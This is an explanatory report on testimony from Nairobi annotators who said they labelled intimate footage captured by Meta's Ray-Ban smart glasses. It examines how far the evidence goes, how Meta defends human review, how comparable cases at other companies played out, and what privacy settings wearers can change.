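# What Kenyan annotators say they saw in footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses

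## The glasses, the labelling work and the newspaper investigation

On 27 February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published an investigation into what happens to pictures and video from Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. Workers in Nairobi told the reporters that they labelled such footage for Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, and that some of it showed people undressing, using the toilet or having sex. Much of the dispute since then depends on how the glasses send data to Meta and what labelling involves, and buyers see little of either.

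### The glasses and their assistant

Ray-Ban Meta glasses look much like ordinary Ray-Bans. The frame holds a camera, microphones and small speakers, so the wearer can take photos, film, make calls and listen to music without taking out a phone. A small light on the frame is on while the camera takes photos or video. Meta makes the glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban. Their first joint product, Ray-Ban Stories, came out in 2021, according to Road to VR's *Meta Sold Over 7 Million Smart Glasses Last Year*, and Ray-Ban Meta followed in October 2023. By March 2026 the range also included two Oakley models for athletes and the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in the lens (EssilorLuxottica, 2026).

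Sales rose sharply in 2025. EssilorLuxottica sold two million pairs in 2023 and 2024 combined, according to Subin's *EssilorLuxottica says it sold over 7M Meta AI glasses in 2025*, written for the American broadcaster CNBC. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reports more than seven million for 2025 alone. UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* puts the total since launch at around nine million, though a few weeks of sales may be counted twice because the company announced the two million figure in February 2025. More importantly, the seven million includes Oakley as well as Ray-Ban frames, so it is not a count of only the Ray-Ban glasses named in the newspapers' headlines.

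People kept buying the glasses after the scandal. EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026) reports that revenue from AI glasses almost doubled in the second quarter of 2026, though KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* noted signs of slower growth by October. These figures don't measure how many wearers had their footage labelled in Nairobi, since a pair left in a drawer or used only for music produces no images to label.

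Unlike a camera on a strap, the glasses have Meta AI, a voice assistant that can answer questions about whatever the camera is pointing at. The wearer usually starts it by saying "Hey Meta", though some of the frames that EssilorLuxottica and Meta announced in March 2026 also have a button for it. If a wearer looks at a shop sign in Lisbon and asks what it means, the glasses take a picture and send it to Meta with the question. Meta's computers work out a reply, which the wearer hears through the speakers. A question sent with a picture is called a visual query.

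A second mode, Live AI, sends Meta AI continuous video instead of the single picture used for a visual query, so the wearer can cook a meal and ask about each step along the way. The camera and microphone stay on for the whole conversation, according to TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses raise privacy alarms as data labelers review intimate recordings*. A session therefore captures everything in front of the wearer, including whatever the wearer has stopped thinking about.

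In both modes the pictures have to leave the glasses. *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta's Ray-Bans* (Klosowski, 2026), a guide for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, warns that none of the AI features runs on the device alone. A holiday video that the wearer films for an album is a different case, at least in principle. It remains in dispute which kind of recording the workers in Nairobi were watching.

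### What an annotator does

An annotator labels images, video, speech or text so that an AI system can learn from them. Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford research project that rates companies on how they treat workers, says people in this and similar jobs clean, label and validate the data on which machine learning depends. Workers in Nairobi labelled, described and categorised objects in images and videos for Meta, according to the German technology site The Decoder.

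An annotator might be given a frame from somebody's kitchen, with a kettle, two mugs and a phone on the counter. The annotator outlines and names each object, perhaps notes that the kettle hides half of one mug, and goes on to the next frame. One labelled frame is of little use for training, but many thousands, showing mugs of many shapes in poor light and at odd angles, give a vision model enough examples to pick out a mug on a counter that was never in its training data. Software sometimes draws the first outlines. For SAM 3, a Meta model that finds and outlines objects, software proposed outlines and people corrected them, as The Decoder also describes.

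Annotators working on the glasses also checked transcripts to see whether the assistant had correctly answered questions about what was in view, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*. For example, a wearer might hold up a sprig of mint and ask what it is, and Meta AI might answer that it is basil. An annotator given the picture and transcript would mark the answer as wrong. The usual term for this is human review, in which people, often contractors, look at what users sent to an AI system and how it replied.

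The judgements annotators make can be very small. *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025) describes a Nairobi worker named Ken who is awake at three in the morning, reviewing a clip of waves on a beach and another of a woman in a yoga pose. He has watched each several times to decide whether it is in slow motion.

AI companies pay people to label footage because a model that learns from examples needs a great many of them labelled, and a person is often the most reliable judge of what a picture shows. Photos from the web are only a partial substitute, because people aim and frame them, while a camera in a pair of glasses moves with the head and may capture half a table and someone's elbow. Training on such pictures helps Meta's assistant handle them. Meta also needs to know how often the assistant makes mistakes, and it cannot rely entirely on the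 assistant to check, since a model that mistook mint for basil may well repeat the error.

Whoever outlines the mug also sees the rest of the kitchen and anyone standing in it. To protect privacy, a company can remove sensitive clips beforehand or use software to blur faces, and how well Meta's filters worked is in dispute. But someone still has to look at every frame that people label, so it is not very surprising that workers in Nairobi saw the insides of strangers' homes. The claims that need evidence are that intimate scenes reached the workers and that the wearers did not know.

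### Sama, Nairobi and European law

The annotators who spoke to the newspapers worked in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company that labels data for AI developers at centres in East Africa. Sama began in 2008 as a social enterprise, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), which draws on fieldwork at three of Sama's centres, describes the company as one of the pioneers of "impact sourcing", the practice of hiring disadvantaged people for outsourced work in order to reduce poverty. 404 Media places Sama's headquarters in San Francisco, while other outlets call it a Kenyan company. Meta has since ended the contract, which Sama said affected 1,108 workers, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

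Data labelling is a familiar job in Kenya. 404 Media's reporter spent a few days there in 2026 and found that nearly everyone they talked to had worked as a data labeller or content moderator, or knew somebody who had. The newspapers therefore mainly revealed what material was being labelled, rather than that the work existed.

The reporters also had a legal reason to follow the footage from Sweden to Kenya. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, covers video in which someone is recognisable. It requires companies to have a legal ground for using such data and to tell people what they do with it. It also sets conditions for sending the data outside the EU.

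### How the reporters worked

The English version of the article is titled *Meta's AI Smart Glasses and Data Privacy Concerns: Workers Say "We See Everything"*. Four journalists share the byline: Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance reporter based in Kenya, Ahmed Abdigadir, Julia Lindblom and Erik Norman. Many later accounts name only the first three. One is *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026), a post on the widely read American technology blog Daring Fireball. Lindblom had written about big technology companies before. *De sitter og gransker dypt intimt datamateriale* (Nag, 2026), an article in the Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen, mentions her book on Amazon, which came out in Norway in 2023.

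The investigation relies mainly on interviews. The reporters spoke with more than 30 Sama employees at various levels of the company, several of whom had annotated video, images or speech for Meta's AI systems, according to Ars Technica's *Workers report watching Ray-Ban Meta-shot footage of people using the bathroom* (2026). The workers spoke anonymously. The newspaper article opens with the reporters meeting one of them at the top of a Nairobi hotel, in a scene quoted by Daring Fireball. He is nervous and could lose everything if his employer learned of the meeting.

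The reporters also interviewed former Meta employees in the United States, who had reportedly watched live annotation for several of the company's projects. The reporters bought a pair of the glasses in Gothenburg to see what customers learn in the shop and what the device sends once it is switched on.

Sources differ on when the investigation was published. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* (2026), an early report from an African technology news site, gives the date as 27 February, and Fortune (2026) also refers to a February investigation. Speak, in *Kenyan Workers Training Meta’s AI Glasses Report Viewing Users’ Intimate Moments*, dates it to March. The March date is common because most readers outside Sweden first heard of the investigation that month, when it was covered by TechCabal (4 March), Ars Technica (5 March), Daring Fireball (9 March) and Klosowski's guide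 (10 March). A worker's remark can read slightly differently from one outlet to the next, partly because Ars Technica worked from a machine translation while Daring Fireball quoted an English text.

The series ran in Sweden as *Dina ögon, deras data* ("Your eyes, their data"). In November, Journalisten's *De kan vinna Stora Journalistpriset* (2026) announced that the series had earned Lindblom, Abdigadir and Lepapa a nomination for the year's best revelation at Stora Journalistpriset, a Swedish journalism award. Inas Hamdan of the newspaper Expressen won the prize, according to Journalisten's *De tog hem Stora Journalistpriset* (2026).

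### The limits of the evidence

According to Ars Technica, the reporters said they had no access to the material that Sama's workers handled or to the area where the annotation took place. The investigation's account of the footage therefore rests entirely on testimony. The reporters could not check a worker's description against the recording, or establish who made the recording and when.

More than 30 people talked to the newspapers, but not all of them had watched intimate footage from the glasses, and some had worked on projects other than Meta's glasses. Ars Technica attributes the accounts of sex and bathroom visits to "several people", which is vague but more relevant than the total number of interviews. Readers cannot tell whether two workers who describe similar scenes saw the same recording.

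Because the workers are anonymous, outsiders can't check who they are, which projects they worked on or for how long. But the reporters met people who feared for their jobs, and it is hard to see what such a worker would gain by inventing an account of a stranger's bathroom. Several people also gave similar accounts, which makes invention or misunderstanding less likely, unless they were only repeating what they had heard from colleagues.

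The workers' own descriptions are the only evidence of what annotators had on their screens. A former Meta employee who watched annotation in progress can support the claim that people, and not only software, handled users' data, but this account does not confirm what was in a particular clip in Nairobi. The pair of glasses from Gothenburg could show what data leave the device and what a shop assistant tells a customer, but not what an annotator later saw.

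## What the annotators in Nairobi say they saw

The reporters interviewed 32 Sama employees in Nairobi, nine of whom worked on video, images or audio for Meta's AI systems (Kanchwala, 2026, *Shocking! Meta Ray-Ban AI Smart Glasses Users Are Being Watched Having Sex*). The number of likely eyewitnesses is therefore closer to nine than to 32, though some of the others may have handled such footage earlier. When the newspapers write that "several" workers described something, they probably mean a handful of people.

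It is hard to count the workers more exactly because the article attributes quotations to "one of them" or "another worker", so the same person may be quoted twice. Some of the material appears only in the reporters' summary, without quotations. The summary doesn't show who said what, but it isn't necessarily weaker evidence, since the reporters may have heard the same thing from several people.

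### Living rooms, bathrooms and sex

The article's headline comes from one worker's statement, "We see everything – from living rooms to naked bodies." According to Giacomo (2026), an online post that copies out the passage, the worker then said that Meta has this type of content in its databases and that the people in it are "real people like you and me". Annotators are good witnesses to what appeared on their screens, but they can only infer what Meta stores and for how long.

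Later coverage mostly left out the living rooms, which are at the routine end of the range, along with the flower pots and traffic signs that Kanchwala gives as typical things to outline and label. The worker's sentence shows how wide the range was, but not how much of the work fell at either end.

The claims about toilet and undressing clips have the best support. PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) quotes the nervous worker whom the reporters met at the hotel as saying that in some videos "you can see someone going to the toilet, or getting undressed". Kanchwala quotes him as saying "undressing naked", which makes the nudity explicit. The reporters also write, in their own words, that several workers described "bathroom visits, sex and other intimate moments", a sentence reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Annotators in Kenya Describe How They Review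 Sensitive Data*. "Several" covers the whole list, so it is unclear how many workers described each item.

"Bathroom visits" is also vague. Glasses worn by someone sitting on a toilet film mainly the opposite wall and the wearer's knees, while a wearer who walks in on someone else films much more. The workers' published words don't make clear which of these they usually saw. The headline of Kanchwala's article goes further and describes wearers as "even pooping".

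Another worker talked about people coming out of bathrooms. Kanchwala describes them as the wearers' partners, and naked. In the quotation given in the A Learning Day blog post *The cost of the smarts behind smart glasses* (2026), the worker begins more tentatively, saying that someone "may have been walking around with the glasses" or happened to have them on. The worker seems to be explaining how such clips come about, and it is hard to tell whether the account is based on one recording or several. Kanchwala goes further, stating that the partners "had no idea they were being recorded". That may well be true, but an annotator would have had to guess it from how the partners behaved.

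The reporters use the word "several" about footage of sex, and one worker gave a more specific account. The worker described footage of someone wearing the glasses during sex, and said this was why the material was so extremely sensitive. The camera was therefore on a participant's face, and the wearer must have known that the glasses were on but may not have known that they were recording. The Decoder, in *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*, shortens this to "sex videos", which many readers would take to mean videos filmed on purpose, though it is unclear from the worker's account whether they were.

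### The clip from the bedside table

The claim that the glasses kept recording after someone took them off rests on one worker's description of a single clip. The worker's whole account, as quoted by A Learning a Day, is that a man "puts the glasses on the bedside table" and leaves the room, and that his wife comes in soon afterwards and changes her clothes.

The worker called the woman the man's "wife", presumably because she walked into the bedroom and changed there. That is a fair guess, though she could have been a girlfriend or a guest. The worker does not mention how long the recording lasted, whether the recording light was on, whether the woman looked towards the glasses, or what the man had been doing with them beforehand.

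The man may have asked the assistant something or started a video, then forgotten about it and gone to make coffee. Or he may have left the glasses pointing at the room because he wanted to film his partner. The annotators' general view that wearers did not know what they were recording supports the first explanation. But the few details in the quotation are equally consistent with the second, in which case the clip would be evidence of his conduct more than of a device recording without its owner's knowledge.

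Later accounts expanded on the clip. TechCabal described the wife as "presumably unaware", which at least makes clear that this is a guess. eWeek turned the single clip into "recordings captured after glasses were left running in private spaces", and the plural suggests a pattern. WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* (2026) opens by warning owners in general that the camera might still be recording when they set the glasses down on the nightstand. One clip is enough to show that this can happen, but not that it happens often or that the glasses record by themselves.

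Some outlets also offered an explanation for how the footage came to be recorded. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* describes the workers' material as visual queries, sometimes triggered by accident. That explanation does not appear in the newspapers' English text, and the worker who described the bedroom gave no technical explanation.

### Pornography and bank cards

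The reporters write that workers described people watching pornography while wearing the glasses. They attribute this to "the workers" without quoting anyone or giving a number. The camera points roughly where the wearer's head points, so such a clip presumably exposes what the wearer likes to watch by showing a laptop or phone screen, though it may show nothing of the wearer except a hand.

An annotator working quickly could count a naked body on a laptop screen along with those the glasses filmed directly, which complicates the rest of the testimony a little. The newspapers list pornography separately from sex filmed with the glasses, so the workers evidently made the distinction at least some of the time. It is harder to know whether they made it each time they spoke of nudity.

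Bank cards come up in the same sentence. According to the passage that Giacomo copied, the workers described videos in which people's cards are "visible by mistake". This is also a summary, and we can't tell from it how many workers described such videos or whether anyone could read the card numbers.

The bank card detail was exaggerated more than any other in the retelling. PetaPixel refers to "financial information such as credit card details", which is close to the original but implies legible numbers. WeeTracker describes people "entering credit card details", which implies that the annotator watched a purchase. Fortune (2026) mentions "sensitive financial documents", though most readers wouldn't call a bank card a document. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* describes people handling bank details, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its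 AI glasses*, describes them "handling financial information", apparently following the wording of an American lawsuit against Meta. Each change is small, but someone who read only the later versions would believe that workers in Nairobi had watched customers pay their bills, which is not in the original.

The newspapers also report a worker's prediction that such clips could cause "enormous scandals" if they leaked. The prediction suggests that the worker thought somebody would recognise the people in the footage.

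### What people said to the assistant

The transcripts that some annotators checked could also be private. Kanchwala reports that they included talk of crimes and protests, and quotes one worker who said they were not only greetings and that "it can be very dark things too". The newspapers' examples also include a man's sexual remarks about a woman.

"Dark" could describe something serious or fairly minor. The worker's remark about crime could refer to a wearer asking about a murder in the news or to one admitting to a burglary. A question about a protest may be about which streets are closed, though in some countries asking it could also put the speaker in danger.

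Wearers can forget that a camera is filming them more easily than they can forget that they are asking the assistant a question, so the transcripts are less likely than the videos to have been recorded without their noticing. The exception is when the assistant started by mistake and transcribed a conversation meant for somebody else in the room. A wearer who asked a question on purpose knew that a computer was listening, but may have been surprised that a person in Nairobi would read it.

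### The annotators' view of what wearers knew

The worker at the hotel did not think the people in the toilet and undressing videos knew. If they had, he said, they would not have been recording. The worker who mentioned living rooms and naked bodies similarly said that people sometimes film themselves by mistake and may "not even know what they are recording".

The clips give reason to think that wearers forget the camera or don't realise it is on. Hardly anyone has a reason to film a trip to the toilet, let alone send the footage to Meta. Several other clips also look accidental. Someone showing off a new kitchen would have moved the bank card first, and someone filming a partner with the partner's agreement would hardly do it by walking past the bathroom in camera glasses. Forgetfulness or unawareness would explain nearly everything the workers described, whereas deliberate filming would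 require a separate odd motive for each clip. The annotators were also unusually well placed to judge, because people who watch strangers' footage every night for a living probably learn to tell deliberate shots from accidental ones.

The argument is weaker for sex. Plenty of couples film themselves, and a hands-free camera would appeal to them. The bedside clip is doubtful evidence because the man may have known the camera was on. People watching pornography probably weren't thinking about the glasses, which supports the annotators, although they could also have known the camera was on and not cared.

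The word "know" is also ambiguous, because a wearer may not realise that the camera is recording, or may realise it but not know that a stranger will watch the footage. The hotel worker's remark is about the first, since he says they would not have been *recording*. Yet much of the footage would look the same if only the second were true. If a couple film themselves in bed, believing that the video will stay between them, an annotator cannot tell their clip from one recorded by accident. Fortune attributes the workers' access to users who opted in to sharing data for AI training. Even if that is right, someone who opted in may not be thinking of it when they wear the glasses in the bathroom months later.

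Whatever the wearer knew, the woman in the bedroom and the partner coming out of the bathroom did not own the recording and may not have known it existed. The hotel worker's reasoning does not really apply to them, because the decision to record was not theirs.

### Other accounts from Nairobi

The closest thing to a second source is a complaint filed with Kenya's data protection office by Oversight Lab Africa, an organisation led by the Kenyan lawyer Mercy Mutemi. According to the Kenyan newspaper Nation, employees say in the complaint that they had to label clips containing explicit sexual content, bank details and pornography, and that they came across disturbing exchanges between users and Meta AI. This list is almost identical to the newspapers' list.

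The complaint corroborates the Swedish article if the employees it cites are people the reporters never met. If they are the same people, the complaint adds no new witness, though it carries some weight because they stood by their account before a public authority. A complaint drafted after the article appeared may also have borrowed the article's categories. *Nation*'s summary describes no individual clip that would help to decide.

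Sama partly disputes the complaint. It told Nation that it knew of no workflows that contained sexual or objectionable material, or that left faces or other sensitive details "continually unblurred", and that it would keep investigating. The first denial directly contradicts the workers' accounts unless "workflow" means a project set up to handle such content, in which case a toilet clip that ended up in an ordinary batch of kitchens and street signs would not count. The second denial covers only continual failures to blur. Sama did not claim in either denial that no annotator ever saw someone undress.

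The same *Nation* article quotes Naftali Wambalo, a former moderator, on graphic images, sexual activity and child exploitation. Wambalo was describing earlier content moderation, done from hotel rooms during the Covid-19 pandemic, not footage from the glasses. Wambalo was among nearly 200 workers who took Meta to court in 2023, and those workers saw things far worse than anything in the accounts of the glasses.

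Speaking under his own name, Michael Geoffrey Asia, a former Sama annotator who worked on various Meta projects, told 404 Media's Jason Koebler that the tasks involved describing a video, or finding the faces in pictures of people, drawing boxes around them and labelling them. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, connects this with the Swedish investigation, which had come out shortly before. Asia's account makes the anonymous workers more believable on one point, that Sama's staff looked closely at people in footage for Meta. However, Asia doesn't describe seeing any intimate scenes or link the videos to the glasses.

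*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) includes an account from a night-shift worker identified as Grace, who worked on Meta's AI products and had been at Sama for more than a decade. She doesn't describe any clips either, but she says that Meta cleared all the queues around midnight on the night the investigation came out, and that the annotators received no more work. If she is right about the timing, somebody at Meta took the story seriously within hours. Meta would be expected to clear the queues if they held embarrassing material, but a cautious company might also do so before finding out whether they did.

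An American lawsuit that followed the investigation is sometimes cited alongside the workers' accounts, but the original complaint relies on the newspapers' reports and is not separate testimony about what annotators saw. The lawyer Clarkson told Fortune that many people who do not own the glasses had come forward about wearers recording them in their daily lives. These people can give first-hand accounts of being recorded, but not of what Meta did with the video.

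### How common, from where and of whom

Nobody who described the clips gave a number showing how common they were. The hotel worker said "some videos". Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* refers to "repeated exposure", which may be accurate for some annotators, but the original gives no such frequency.

The annotators' testimony does little to establish how common intimate footage is, as some invented numbers show. If an annotator labels 300 clips in a shift and one clip in a thousand shows somebody naked, the annotator would see one about every third or fourth shift, remember it, and truthfully tell a reporter that such clips come up. The other 99.9 per cent of the clips would show ordinary things such as sofas and pavements. A hundred annotators would together see about thirty clips of naked people per shift. Intimate footage could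 therefore be a very small share of what the glasses send and still be a regular part of the job, and Meta and its critics could describe the same rate differently and both sound right.

Even a reliable count from one annotator would be of limited use for estimating how often wearers record such scenes. Meta might choose clips for labelling at random, or it might prefer those that the assistant handled badly. The assistant is likely to handle a dark bedroom filmed from a bedside table badly, so in the second case such scenes would be more common in the annotators' clips than in wearers' footage overall.

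The evidence about which countries the clips came from is even weaker. In the passage reproduced by Pixel Envy, the reporters write that the clips "appear to come straight out of Western homes". This is a summary of the workers' impression. Furniture, plug sockets or the language on a cereal box might support it, and people who annotate speech would have heard what language the wearer spoke. But "Western" could mean Ohio or Gothenburg, and whether European privacy law applies to a recording depends on which it is. No country is given for any of the clips described, so the testimony alone does not establish that a Swede, or anyone else in the EU, was in them.

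The workers gave few details about who the wearers were, mentioning a man with a bedside table, some unnamed partners and "real people like you and me". The descriptions could involve dozens of households, though a few could come from one careless owner whose clips reached several annotators. The workers had no way of contacting the people they saw, according to The Next Web, so they could not ask a wearer whether a recording was an accident, or the woman in the bedroom whether she had noticed the glasses.

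## Meta's defence of letting contractors review footage

Meta doesn't deny that people review pictures and video from the glasses. It argues that reviewers see only what wearers have shared with its assistant, that software filters the material first, and that human review improves the assistant. Most of this is compatible with what the annotators described, so the dispute is more about whether Meta had a good reason to show them intimate footage than about whether they saw any.

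### Meta's case

Meta says contractors never see ordinary photos and videos taken with the glasses. These stay on the glasses until the wearer imports them to the phone's photo gallery, according to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*. Wearers can also turn on cloud storage, which keeps copies on Meta's servers for 30 days. Even then, Meta doesn't use them to train AI or for advertising, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* (2026). UploadVR, which is critical of the review system, accepts this distinction. If it is right, annotators would not see a video of a child's birthday party filmed by someone who never asks the assistant anything.

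When a wearer asks Meta AI about something in view, Meta may pass the picture or video to a contractor for review. The company can point out that it never hid this, since its terms, as quoted by TechRound, allow for review that is "automated or manual (human)". Critics dispute that a line in the terms amounts to consent.

Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) gives the company's fullest explanation of why it wants people for this work, though it covers sound rather than pictures. If a wearer says "Hey Meta, next song", a reviewer can check whether the glasses skipped to the next song. Reviewers help most with requests that machines are likely to misinterpret, and Meta wants the assistant to understand many accents and dialects. The same reasoning applies to pictures, for instance when the assistant mistakes one packet of pills for another.

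That example matters because Meta promotes the glasses to people who are blind or have low vision. A wrong answer about a label or a bus number harms them far more than it harms someone who can look again. This is probably the best argument for human review, although Meta doesn't put it quite this way. But the people who gain most from a better assistant also send it the most pictures. Engadget advises wearers not to use the AI features on documents with personal details, but someone who needs a bank letter read aloud would find that hard to follow.

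Meta also says its safeguards include software that filters pictures before contractors see them. For voice recordings, it says it changes the pitch, vets its reviewers and limits them to what each task requires. UploadVR adds that the Nairobi facility stopped workers from bringing in recording devices.

The weakest part of Meta's case is its use of the word "share". Most people would say they had shared a photo if they had sent it to somebody. In its July answers to common questions, Meta (2026) lists using Meta AI as a way of sharing, alongside sending pictures to friends and posting them on social media. By that definition, a man who asks the assistant why his boiler is flashing has also shared whatever else is in the picture. Engadget notes that the glasses don't save pictures taken for the assistant to the user's camera roll, so he may not know what else he shared. If the assistant started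 by mistake, he didn't choose to share anything.

### How the answers came

Meta was slow to make this case. The Swedish reporters asked the company questions for two months and got one emailed reply, about Live AI. Kanchwala noted on 5 March that Meta had said people might review interactions but had not directly addressed such footage reaching annotators.

After the story spread beyond Sweden, Meta told BBC News that "like other companies" it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, and that this data is "first filtered to protect people's privacy", according to TechRound. UploadVR reported that Meta also said the filtering blurs faces and number plates, and that the recording light comes on whenever the camera captures anything.

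In August a Meta spokesperson gave Engadget much the same answer in more cautious wording, saying that the company takes "steps to filter this data" and tries to "help prevent identifying information from being reviewed". Both phrases allow for failures. They also cover less than a worried customer might assume, because they concern who is in the footage and not what that person is doing. Even if the filter worked exactly as Meta describes, an annotator could still see a clip of a naked woman with her face blurred.

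*Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, Sunglass Hut's guide for sales staff, includes a question about whether moderators see private moments, and the answer matches the August statement almost word for word. The guide also tells staff to acknowledge a customer's concern honestly while "shifting the focus to photo privacy and the bystander LED". Contractors have nothing to do with photo privacy, so a customer who asks about annotators may leave the shop reassured about a different issue.

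Meta's July answers have the same problem. The company answers the question of who can see a wearer's photos and videos with "You, and only you", unless the wearer shares them. That is defensible for the wearer's album. But the page mentions Meta AI only as one of the places where a wearer might share a picture, and it doesn't mention contractors, even though the company had confirmed to the BBC four months earlier that it used them.

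In these statements, Meta says only that contractors "sometimes" review pictures and doesn't explain how it chooses which ones they see. Nor has it explained how the toilet and bedroom clips got through its filter, or said whether it regards them as failures. According to *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026), American senators were still asking in November whether images of strangers end up in AI training.

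### What happened at other companies

Meta is right that other companies do this. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of people listening to recordings from its Echo speakers so that Alexa, its voice assistant, would understand speech better. Some of the recordings caught intimate conversations. That summer Amazon added a setting that let customers exclude their recordings from human review.

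The Guardian published a similar report about Apple's assistant, Siri, in July 2019. A contractor described hearing medical details, drug deals and couples having sex, often because Siri had started by accident. Apple said that reviewers heard less than one per cent of daily requests. Meta has given no such figure in its statements about the glasses. Apple suspended the programme within days and later apologised. When it resumed reviews, it used only recordings from customers who had opted in, and its own employees listened to them.

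The nearest precedent with a camera involves iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners. In December 2022 Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that Roombas had photographed people at home in 2020, including a woman on the toilet, and that iRobot had sent the images to the labelling company Scale AI. Gig workers in Venezuela then posted some of them in online groups. iRobot replied that the robots were modified test devices it had never sold, and that the people in those homes were employees or paid testers who had signed agreements. The robots carried a label warning that they were recording video. Some testers later told Guo they felt misled because they had not understood that people would look at the images.

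In August 2025 Business Insider reported on contractors who read people's conversations with Meta's chatbot. Four of them described seeing names, phone numbers and other personal details, and some users had sent explicit photos. Meta replied that it limits the personal information contractors see and tells them how to handle any they come across. The company therefore had good reason to expect private material in its review queues at least six months before the Swedish investigation.

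### How far the comparison goes

Meta's comparison with other companies holds for the basic practice. All of these companies used people to check or label what machines had recorded, and each time those people came across private moments. The public learned about it mostly from workers and reporters. A practice can therefore be common in the industry and still surprise nearly every customer, and Meta's argument that others do the same addresses only how common it is.

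Meta's defence also leaves out that the other companies later gave customers a choice. Amazon let customers refuse human review, and Apple stopped using recordings without permission. Google, which also has people review conversations with its Gemini assistant, allows an opt-out, according to UploadVR. When Meta cited other companies in March 2026, UploadVR found no way for Meta's users to opt out, and The Decoder reported that they couldn't turn the processing off.

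People also wear camera glasses into the bathroom and the changing room, while an Echo in the kitchen only picks up sound from around it. People take phones to those places too, but they usually have to take the phone out and aim it before its camera captures much. The Roomba had a camera and moved around by itself, but it filmed only from floor level and, in the case Guo reported, in the homes of people who had agreed to test it.

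The glasses also record other people far more often than chatbot users mention them, because the camera films whoever is in front of the wearer. EFF compares putting on the glasses to strapping a dashcam to your face. Meta could fairly reply that smart speakers also record visitors who haven't been asked to accept Amazon's terms, though a few seconds of an unknown voice rarely expose a guest as much as a picture of her undressing, even if the software has blurred her face.

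It is also unclear how much Meta needs its customers' footage. Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026*, an analyst's report from September, suggests that Meta could use pictures taken for the assistant only to answer the user's question, without showing them to anyone or training AI on them. Apple takes this approach with new summary tools for its watch, according to the report. Meta seems to have considered something similar. The Financial Times described prototype glasses that would take photos every few seconds, and Meta would not store the raw footage, according to Fortune (2026).

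Meta could pay volunteers to record training footage, as it has done, or at least helped to do, before. Ego4D, a research project it ran with universities, collected more than 3,000 hours of video from people who had agreed to wear head-mounted cameras. Volunteers know that someone will watch and probably don't ask an assistant the things that customers ask at home, so Meta would learn less about how the product fails in ordinary use. That is a real drawback, but a much smaller one than having no training data at all, so the case for using footage from customers' bedrooms looks weaker than the case for human review in general.

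### What wearers can refuse now

In 2024, wearers could still decline to have Meta keep their voice recordings, according to PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice*. Meta then withdrew that option, and it could also use any pictures shared with Meta AI for training unless the wearer turned off voice commands, according to EMARKETER's *Ray-Ban Smart Glasses users lose opt-out as Meta prioritizes AI training*. Turning off voice commands meant losing many of the glasses' smart features. Under the 2025 voice notice, however, owners of the older Ray-Ban Stories could turn off storage and keep using voice controls without any reviewer hearing them.

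In September 2026 Meta began letting wearers opt out of having the company train on what the glasses capture for the assistant, Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*. If a wearer turns off the setting "Store visual data from AI experiences", Meta doesn't store the pictures or train on them, and people can't view them, according to The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026). The only drawback Meta mentions is that visual reminders may work less well.

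This brings Meta roughly level with Google, though not with Apple, because the wearer has to find the setting and refuse. It also weakens the earlier defence if the assistant works almost as well for someone who keeps their pictures from reviewers, because Meta could then have offered the choice in March, or when it launched the feature. Meta can still argue that everyone benefits from the pictures of wearers who leave the setting on, and an opt-out produces many more of these pictures than an opt-in would, since most people never change a default.

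The setting applies only to future pictures, so it doesn't affect a clip that Meta processed in 2025. It also doesn't cover pictures that someone sends to Meta AI through Messenger or Instagram, and Meta can still keep text descriptions that its AI has written of an image, as The News International explains. A written description of a woman getting changed is much less intrusive than the video, but it is still intrusive. A hurried owner could also easily turn off the wrong setting, because a similar-sounding one for "Additional Data" covers information on how people use their devices and has no effect on photos and videos.

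Voice recordings follow different rules. According to Engadget, Europeans can stop Meta from storing them, but Americans can only delete them afterwards in the app. Under the 2025 notice, Meta keeps recordings for up to a year unless the user deletes them. When its systems detect a false activation, Meta deletes the recording within 90 days, but a reviewer could still hear the accidentally recorded conversation before then.

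The wearer controls all of these settings, so the woman who changed her clothes in front of the bedside table would have had to ask her husband to adjust them in the app.

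## The objection that wearers and the people filmed never agreed

Privacy settings help only people who know there is something to switch off. Privacy critics argue that to agree to what the annotators described, a wearer would have to know that the glasses were taking a picture, that the picture left the glasses, that a person might look at it, and that this person might be in Kenya. They say Meta's terms don't make this clear. The partner who walked out of the bathroom had not accepted any terms.

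Most of the time, most wearers probably know that the camera is in use, since someone who asks what a plant is called expects the camera to capture it. Many will also guess that the answer comes from Meta's computers. They are much less likely to guess that a stranger at a desk in Nairobi may see the footage, and the critics' case is strongest on this point.

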